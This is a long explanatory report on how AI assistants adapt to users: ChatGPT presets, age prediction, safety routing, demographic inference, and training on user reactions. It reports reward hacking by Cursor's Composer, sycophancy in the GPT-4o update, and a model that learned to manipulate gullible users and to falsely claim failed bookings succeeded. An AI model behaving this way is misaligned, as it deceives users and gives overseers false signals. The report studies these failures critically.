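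ChatGPT combines presets with automatic adjustment. Presets are predictable, and users know why the tone changed, but most people rarely adjust their settings. Automatic adjustment applies to everyone and can vary between conversations, but its changes may go unexplained. The Adaptation Paradox experiment provides slight support for a stable style, but it tested constant rewriting of the tone, which is very different from occasionally using a relevant fact from an earlier chat.

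### Manner and substance

Manner is how an answer sounds and looks, including its tone, length and layout. Substance is what the answer tells the user, including its facts, advice and warnings and how certain it is. A sensible rule would be to adjust manner to the person, and substance only when something about the person is relevant to the question. The tea recommendations should reflect the user's taste because a good recommendation depends on it, but that taste shouldn't affect whether ChatGPT thinks their business plan will work.

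The rule is hard to follow because changing the manner of an answer often changes its substance. Shortening an answer, for example, means choosing what to leave out. OpenAI illustrates its August update with a user who asks whether they can cycle to a San Francisco beach after work without getting soaked. The older model's long answer includes a warning about high surf and rip currents, in case the user plans to stay at the beach. The newer model's much shorter answer omits the warning. OpenAI presents the short answer as better, and it is for someone who only wants to stay dry, but someone who goes for a swim would be better off with the long one.

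Changing the tone can also remove content, even though ChatGPT's warmth setting is meant to leave answers equally complete. In OpenAI's own example about preparing for a job interview, the neutral answer recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. The warm answer includes "You've got this" and some encouragement, but neither tip. Derner and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to vary only tone. Their friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and added remarks about landmarks, so its users may have done better because of the extra help rather than the warmth.

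A preset can even affect what the model concludes. OpenAI says personalities change only how ChatGPT communicates, and gives sample answers to a user worried that someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. With the "Professional" preset, ChatGPT tells the user they are probably overthinking it, while with "Efficient" it says they can't conclude anything without more data. A model can give different answers to the same question even with identical settings, so one pair of samples doesn't prove that the preset caused the difference. But a style that calls for warmth or bluntness makes some conclusions easier to write than others.

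Matching a user's words could have a similar effect. In the English WildChat conversations, ChatGPT scored 0.213 for convergence on negations such as "not" and "never", compared with 0.081 for its users and almost zero for people talking to each other. Part of this may be harmless repetition of the user's problem. But a model that repeats "this will never work" to match the user's style may also be accepting the claim. Responding to pushback carries the same risk. A new explanation can help a user who misunderstood the first one, but changing a correct conclusion to satisfy the user is sycophancy. Remembering a user's opinions can make a model even more likely to agree with them.

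Derner and colleagues kept the directions the same in both tones by fixing the route in advance and having the chatbot reveal it step by step. A developer can do this when the correct content is known beforehand. For most advice it isn't, so the developer would have to generate answers to the same question in several tones and check whether the facts, warnings and conclusions match.

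## Settings that depend on who the user seems to be

When OpenAI's software classifies a ChatGPT user as probably under 18, ChatGPT changes the content of its answers as well as their tone. It may also switch to a different model when a user seems distressed. OpenAI chose which traits to respond to and how. Language models also react to traits that nobody asked them to use, such as gender, class and dialect, and those reactions are harder to detect and correct.

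### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from how long the account has existed, when it is active, how its use varies over time and what age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. None of these signals is specific to teenagers, so a teacher who asks about algebra homework every weekday afternoon could look much like a pupil.

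ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age can override the date of birth they gave at sign-up. The estimate can change later, so an account that ChatGPT has treated as an adult's for months may move into the version for under-18s, known since August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens. This version reduces content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and encouragement of unhealthy dieting. It also steers students who want a finished assignment towards Study mode, which gives hints and asks questions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version isn't supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

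The only published error rate is for minors judged to be adults, which was about 12% at one point, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At that rate, the system would misjudge 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* includes OpenAI's reply that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. OpenAI's announcement and help page give no rate for adults judged to be minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teen version after the rollout, but the rate can't be estimated from complaints.

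Even a low error rate would flag many adults as minors, because most users are adults. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that 10% of a million accounts belong to minors and the system identifies 88% of them. If it also misjudges 5% of adults, it flags 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so about a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. That share would be higher if minors were rarer, as they probably are among accounts registered to adults, since teenagers who give their real age go straight into the teen version.

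| Minors among a million accounts | Adults misjudged | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 88,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 88,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 3% | 1% | 26,400 | 9,700 | 27% |
| 3% | 5% | 26,400 | 48,500 | 65% |

With 900 million adult users, misjudging just 1% would put 9 million adults in the teen version.

OpenAI defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age, which protects more minors but also puts more adults in the teen version. Suppose leaving a minor in the adult version is four times as bad as putting an adult in the teen version. The system should then flag every account with more than a 20% chance of belonging to a minor, because at 20% the two expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Almost four in five of the accounts flagged just above that threshold belong to adults, so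 a system can misclassify many adults even when it works as intended.

The system may be much less cautious in practice than OpenAI's description suggests. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, tested it for a risk assessment called *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged their age.

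The language model had the right estimate, but the component that applies the protections didn't act on it. A week on a few accounts is too little to measure an error rate, and the age prediction model may need a longer history. But Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that seven days is already a long time for a child to spend in the adult version.

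### How an adult can appeal

When an updated prediction moves an account into the teen version, ChatGPT sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age. The user can also start verification from the Age entry in the account settings, which shows whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18. Persona, an outside company, verifies the user's age by asking for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops predicting that account's age.

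Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. The appeal may therefore replace one estimate with another, though a face is probably better evidence of age than the time of day someone logs in. Some adults object to giving up more personal information to correct OpenAI's mistake.

Access to the appeal also seems to have become less certain. In January, OpenAI promised that misjudged users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By late November, according to its help page, availability varied by account. Adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others have to check whether their account offers the option.

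### Switching models when a user seems distressed

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. It was testing the system by the end of the month. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, links the change to incidents in which ChatGPT validated users' delusions. OpenAI was also facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot.

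This is a rare case of a product setting the thinking level by the user's apparent state rather than by the question. By October, ChatGPT was instead sending these messages to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model that doesn't reason, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The stated reason was to respond more quickly, which makes sense if a person in crisis may not wait for a long answer.

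On September 27, an investigation posted on X found that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety without telling users. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a critic's account, contrasts this with Altman's promise eleven days earlier to treat adult users like adults. OpenAI had first described the system as a response to "acute distress", but The Decoder notes that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later included any sensitive or emotional topic among its triggers.

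A router with a broad trigger will mostly switch people who aren't in danger. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves acute distress, and the router switches all of these along with 1% of the others. About ten in every eleven switched conversations would then involve no acute distress. Such mistakes do little harm if the replacement model answers equally well, but many of the affected users had chosen GPT-4o because they preferred its replies.

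In the reply that Willison (2025) quotes, Turley compared the switch to sending a harder question to a reasoning model. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. This is a reasonable defence of switching, but not of doing so unannounced. One reason to leave out a notice is that it might make a distressed person feel watched and stop writing, but Turley didn't offer that argument. The comparison with hard questions is also imperfect, because someone with a difficult mathematics problem usually wants the stronger model, while someone who wants sympathy from GPT-4o may not want the safer one.

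ChatGPT still switched models for safety in late 2026, after OpenAI had retired most of its other automatic switching. But identifying a vulnerable user doesn't guarantee a suitable answer. Common Sense Media ran the same mental health prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. For these prompts, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Almost every reply before the launch contained a question, typically a safety check such as whether the user felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these differences.

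### Traits that nobody asked the system to use

A model can form an impression of a user's gender, race or class from what they eat and do for fun. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied this in 14,000 simulated conversations with three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating a trait such as their age, and then asked for advice six times. The requests mentioned either neutral items, such as bread, or items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men.

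The researchers used probes to read the models' impressions from their activations. They trained the probes only on the introductions, which contained no stereotyped items, so the probes couldn't have learned in training to associate miso soup with a group. This avoids much of Garg's objection to the earlier probe studies.

When users hadn't mentioned their race, six requests with stereotypically Asian items made the probes more likely to label them Asian. The share of conversations with that label rose from 7.4% to 98.8% for Gemma and from zero to 24.6% for Llama. Gemma's figures are less reliable because its probes also gave increasingly random readings in neutral conversations.

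Users can't find out what a model assumes about them just by asking. When asked a direct question, such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But these assumptions could affect other replies. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival from "my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

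Stating a trait helped, but the models sometimes contradicted it. When users stated their gender and then mentioned interests associated with another, probes on Llama showed the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Steering Gemma, Llama and OLMo's activations towards the stated group largely fixed this. For users who had stated nothing, the researchers tried steering towards "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when asked for stories or advice.

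A wrong guess about someone's background doesn't necessarily make an answer worse. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) measured quality directly and found that all the models it tested performed worse to some degree for users with less formal education, weaker English or both. The largest drop was for people with less education who were also non-native speakers. Among users from outside the United States, the difference was much smaller for those with more education. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. These models are now more than two years old, so the results can't show how large such gaps are today.

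Neplenbroek and colleagues cite other examples. Chen and colleagues, who built the dashboard that displays a model's assumptions about its user, found that the model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it assumed were men than to those it assumed were women. Kantharuban and colleagues (2024) found that a model's recommendations of neighbourhoods and colleges were a worse match for where Black users actually live and study than for where white users do.

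Dialect can matter too. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) argues that even the facts a model gives can depend on how the user writes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models, which score answers during training, are biased against African American Language. Its examples pair an answer in standard English with the same answer in dialect. Some of the dialect versions contain errors such as "That being sate" and "I'd am happy to help", so a low score could partly reflect garbled text.

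Comparisons of real users are hard to interpret because people who write differently often ask about different things. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) avoids this problem by rewriting the same consumer complaints in different styles. The complaints came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a United States regulator. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, which combined two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The models were told to preserve every fact, and each then ruled on the complaints it had rewritten.

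The researchers first explored 144,000 versions of 2,000 complaints, then fixed their analysis and ran it once on 1,000 new complaints. This prevented them from choosing the analysis with the most striking result. But each GPT model judged only its own rewrites, so a difference between the two models could come from the rewriting instead of the decisions.

Such a test also has to distinguish bias from arbitrariness. If a model grants a refund for one version of a complaint and refuses it for another, it may just be sensitive to small changes in wording. Bias requires a consistent pattern across many complaints, such as fewer refunds for the versions that sound poorer. Even then, a model told to write like a poor rural customer may produce a caricature, so real customers might get different results.

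### When different treatment is a worse answer

Using simpler words with a child is helpful if they make the same advice easier to understand. With ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI uses an age estimate to restrict what teenagers see, but apparently not to make replies easier for younger ones to read. In Common Sense Media's tests, replies became about half as long after the launch, but the reading level of mental health replies rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth grade. The testers found no detectable difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

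Withholding information can also help the user. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for a minimum calorie target, ChatGPT refused to give one and urged the user to see a pediatrician. Common Sense Media counted this among the answers it wants teenagers to get. The user's age and illness are both relevant because the number could do harm. The same reasoning can't justify giving less educated users less accurate answers, because education is relevant to how a model should explain a fact but not to whether the fact is true.

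The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. An expert who gets an explanation for beginners will notice and can ask for more detail, while a user who gets a wrong fact, or an answer missing an important warning, may never find out. A system can therefore simplify its wording on fairly weak evidence but needs much stronger evidence to leave something out.

None of these results compares thinking levels between groups of users. The levels could plausibly differ, because a router that estimates difficulty from wording could misclassify questions in plain or non-standard English as easy. A developer could check by sending the same problems in all 36 styles and counting the reasoning tokens. They would also need to compare accuracy to see whether any difference in reasoning affected the answers.

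## Training on users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, trains its coding model, Composer, on how people reacted to the previous version, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Unlike a preset or a stored note, retraining affects everyone who uses the model, so complaints from some programmers can change the code that others get later the same day.

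### From a reaction to new weights

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle.

1. **Collect.** Cursor gathers billions of tokens from people's use of the current version.
2. **Convert.** Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. **Update.** Training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. **Test.** Cursor runs the new version on coding benchmarks to check that it hasn't become worse.
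5. **Release.** If the results are good, users get the new version, and their reactions start the next cycle.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. The retrained Composer 1.5's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but keeping an edit is better evidence that an answer was useful than clicking a thumbs-up.

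Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, which engineers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognize as a fault, since a good assistant also asks when a request is ambiguous. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

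General conversation has no equivalent of a code edit that the user keeps. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used Love reactions, the hearts that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained a chatbot on a weighted mix of that prediction and scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users.

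| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart when saying goodbye, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user had only typed gibberish. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on hearts alone would have done little to keep the chatbot accurate.

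### Learning from the next message

A missing heart reaction doesn't explain what was wrong with a reply, but a user's follow-up message often does. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method for training a model directly from these messages, without ratings or a reward model. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. In SDPO, the model learns to imitate how it would have replied if it had known the user's next message.

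1. The model answers a message, and the user responds.
2. The program adds the user's response to the original prompt, labelled as a future message.
3. With this hint in view, the model calculates how probable each token of its original answer would have been. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The program compares the two probabilities of each token:

advantage = log(probability with the hint ÷ probability without it)

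5. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds a needless sentence, and the user complains. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it 0.06 after seeing the complaint. The comma's advantage is the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training strongly discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its advantage is about +0.1, and training leaves it almost unchanged. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

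Kleine Buening and colleagues tested SDPO on 14,000 real WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 exchanges with a follow-up. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judging model prefers a model's answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its scores for mathematics, coding, creative writing and knowledge also rose slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. These conversations came from a set selected for useful feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%, and its mathematics and coding score fell by 0.6 points.

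All the results on fitting one person's style come from simulated users. In one test, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and also judged the results. After 50 interactions, it chose the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries over the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, training reversed the summaries' style.

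Another test introduced three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and judged the answers. The model kept following the earlier preferences as it learned new ones.

Real people would probably take longer to teach the model, because a simulated user responds every time and never forgets what they want. In the WildChat data that Jin and colleagues classified, multi-turn conversations contained an average of about one message with feedback, so 50 such messages might take 50 conversations. A company would also need to store separate weights, or at least a separate set of changes to the weights, for each user. A simpler alternative, an untrained model with the user's preferences written in its prompt, did about as well as the trained one in some tests, though someone first had to know those preferences.

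### Rewriting disappointing replies

Jin and colleagues developed two versions of an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. The approach uses the same kind of follow-up messages, but also gives the model a persona inferred from the user's past chats.

The first looks for messages that ask for a better answer, such as a request for more detail. These made up 26.5% of user messages in WildChat. A model rewrites the disappointing reply to take account of the complaint, and a filter discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. Training then favours the rewrite over the original, given the conversation and the persona. It does this by increasing the margin

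log(new ÷ old probability of the rewrite) − log(new ÷ old probability of the original),

where "old" refers to a frozen copy of the model. If training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the margin rises from zero to about 1.4.

In the second version, which doesn't need a complaint, the model writes 64 answers to a request and a reward model scores them for quality and fit with the persona. Training then favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

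OpenAI's o3 evaluated both by reading each user's earlier chats and comparing new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often it chose the new answer.

| Training method | Better suited to the user | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 54.6% | 52.0% |
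| Reward model without the persona | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0% | 51.3% |

About 70% of the overall gain from rewriting came from having the model try again without the user's feedback. The persona most clearly affected how well the answers suited the user.

The conversations came from real users, but those users did not judge the new answers. Ten other people compared 50 answers each and preferred the trained models to the original Llama 73% to 74% of the time. In a separate mathematics experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on their comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

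Variety among users also helped. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten people. This makes sense for a model that has to serve everyone, because training on only ten people could teach it habits that other users don't share.

### Why approval is a poor measure of need

The methods treat a lack of feedback differently. Meta's reward model counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, although many of those replies must have been good. SDPO ignores a conversation that ends after one answer. If the user moves to a new topic, it treats the previous answer as neutral or slightly good. A satisfied user who changes topic without comment could therefore count against the model in Meta's system and slightly in its favour in SDPO.

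Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised models for complying with improper requests. In one of their two chat datasets, many users praised the model to encourage it while trying to get around its safety rules. Han and colleagues' reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to counteract this.

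Even sincere, accurate feedback may apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That preference belongs in the memory stored for that user, if anywhere, because training on it could lead the model to give everyone vegan recipes. When a model sorted real complaints, it classified only 48% as ones that should affect answers to other people.

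The most serious problem is that people can approve of answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

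In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and people appeared to use them word for word. Some later regretted sending them, saying "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appears can't reflect that later regret. The researchers measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and some people may want to hand over such decisions. But training on these ratings would reward the behaviour whether or not people came to regret it.

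### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The ratings were one of several changes, along with better use of memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the update without the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

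OpenAI's checks before release included automated tests, hands-on use by experts and an A/B test with a small number of users. The results of the automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but this was weak reassurance because the A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

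By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced the problem quickly because it didn't require new weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

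OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with answers that people soon regret. But if a company measures long-term satisfaction by whether people come back, it may reward dependence. At Meta, people who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, so hearts and return visits can both favour a cheerful chatbot.

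### Learning whom to flatter

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on ratings could harm a small group of users while almost everyone else got good answers. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in.

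The model learned to tell the two groups apart from hints in their background, such as signs of being easily persuaded, and encouraged only the gullible 2%. The result held even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. The model adjusted to each user, but with a bad goal. It inferred what the user would approve of and provided it, which earned the most reward from both groups.

This kind of behaviour is hard to test for. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

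Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it also led to subtler manipulation. In a booking task, the model originally learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. With those conversations removed, it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. But they designed the simulated users so that harmful answers would earn better ratings, and all these models are now old. The experiments show how such ratings can affect training but don't measure how many real people would give them. Composer's tricks confirm that a model trained on live use can learn to exploit gaps in the reward, though Cursor doesn't report any tricks that targeted particular people.

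### How much sycophancy comes from users?

A more recent paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people's preferences are only part of the cause of sycophancy. It tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate sample answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results cover published training data, so they can't rule out a larger effect from live ratings like those OpenAI added.

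People also don't prefer the more agreeable answer in every dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on rival models, people preferred the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. In Community Alignment, which recruits people from five countries to study differences in values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

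Much of this agreement was justified because the user was right, but agreement with users who were wrong is worrying. When users made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while participants in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different questions, but it suggests that a company can reduce sycophancy without giving up human feedback, by changing whom it asks and how.

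Replacing people with an AI judge wouldn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges told to reward qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges told to play those qualities down. The researchers had deliberately chosen qualities likely to cause inappropriate agreement.

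### What users notice that raters miss

The main argument for training on reactions is that users know things nobody else does. Paid raters follow a company's guidelines and judge answers they don't need, whereas a user who runs the code or sends the email finds out whether it worked. Han and colleagues make this argument for Meta's method. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer.

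Attempts to improve models using users' reactions have had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on replies rewritten in response to users' complaints, it improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies underestimate the benefit because the AI judges can't see it. They had models improve 1,000 replies that real users had complained about, both with and without being shown the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 26% of the time without the complaint and 53% with it.

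They then took cases where only the reply written with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a stronger Gemini model which reply was better. It chose the corrected reply only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's replies and 54% for Qwen3-8B's.

Another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, but it agreed only weakly with human checks on the real conversations. The test with errors the researchers had planted is more reliable, because the judge agreed well with human checks there. In that test, complaints still raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

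This casts some doubt on the filter in Jin and colleagues' method, which discards rewrites that a reward model scores below the original. The filter may be removing corrections that only a user would have thought of. But training on rewrites improved the overall result by 23.4 points with the method's quality filters and by only 2.5 without them. An AI judge measured that difference, though, and it might have missed the same corrections. To find out, researchers would have to ask the users who complained whether the new answers solved their problems.

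## How adaptation can reinforce one user's preferences

An assistant can reinforce one user's preferences without any change to the model's weights. The assistant adjusts its replies, the user gets used to them, and the user's next reactions seem to confirm the adjustment. Training on users' reactions can create a similar cycle, but it changes the assistant for everyone. How strongly one user's preferences are reinforced depends on how accurately the system infers them and how easily they change.

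### A small numerical model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a user starts by wanting 200-word replies. Let x be the length they want now, x₀ its starting value, and s the length the system writes. Three things happen at each exchange.

1. The system moves s towards g × x. With g = 1 it reads the user's taste correctly, and with g = 1.2 it writes 20% more than the user wants.
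2. The user gets used to the replies, so x moves towards s by a fraction b of the gap.
3. The user's original taste pulls x back towards x₀ by a fraction k of the distance.

The process comes to rest when s = g × x and the two pulls on taste cancel out, so that b(g − 1)x = k(x − x₀). Solving for x gives

x = k·x₀ ÷ (k − b(g − 1)).

If g = 1, the user's preferred length stays at x₀, however impressionable the user is. If g = 1.2, b = 0.1 and k = 0.05, it rises 67%, from 200 words to 333. The system then writes 400 words, twice what the user originally wanted. If the system adjusts fully at every exchange, half of the shift in preference happens within about 23 exchanges.

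| g | k | Length the user ends up wanting | Length the system ends up writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 143 | 114 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 250 | 275 |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 333 | 400 |
| 1.2 | 0.03 | 600 | 720 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 or less | No resting point | No resting point |

All rows use b = 0.1. When k is exactly 0.02, the length the user wants grows by four words at every exchange indefinitely. Below 0.02, the growth speeds up. In practice, something the model leaves out, such as the user's patience, would stop the growth.

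Once the system has caught up, its replies are always 20% longer than the user currently wants. A system that checks only how well each reply matches the user's current preference would therefore detect no decline.

A reward for pleasing people could push g above 1, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back. Blevins's finding that people move towards ChatGPT's style about as much as towards each other's suggests that b is above zero for wording. But users in the style-matching experiment didn't come to like a chatbot that kept adjusting, so some people may reject an overshoot before they get used to it. Nobody seems to have measured k. The starting point x₀ can also change without the assistant's influence. The 160 people whom Li and colleagues surveyed for HorizonBench sometimes changed their preferences after life events, so a change in taste doesn't show that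 an assistant caused it.

The reassuring result for g = 1 depends on assuming that people drift towards what they are given. Researchers who study recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show, often assume instead that people grow keener on what they are shown. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) describes how this can leave a user seeing only a small part of what is available. In the model in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a perfectly accurate recommender often drives users' interests to extremes quickly. If preferences for tone or length worked like this, an AI model could read them correctly and still push them to extremes.

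### Settings the system never tries

A system can also keep using a worse setting when the user's taste doesn't change, because it sees reactions only to the settings it chose. Suppose a user would be satisfied with 70% of short replies and 90% of long ones. One of the first two long replies is poor, so the system estimates that long replies satisfy this user half the time and switches to short ones. It then sees 70% satisfaction, which is higher than its estimate for long replies, so it keeps writing short ones. Each one makes the system surer about short replies, but its estimate for long replies stays at 50% because it gets no new evidence about them.

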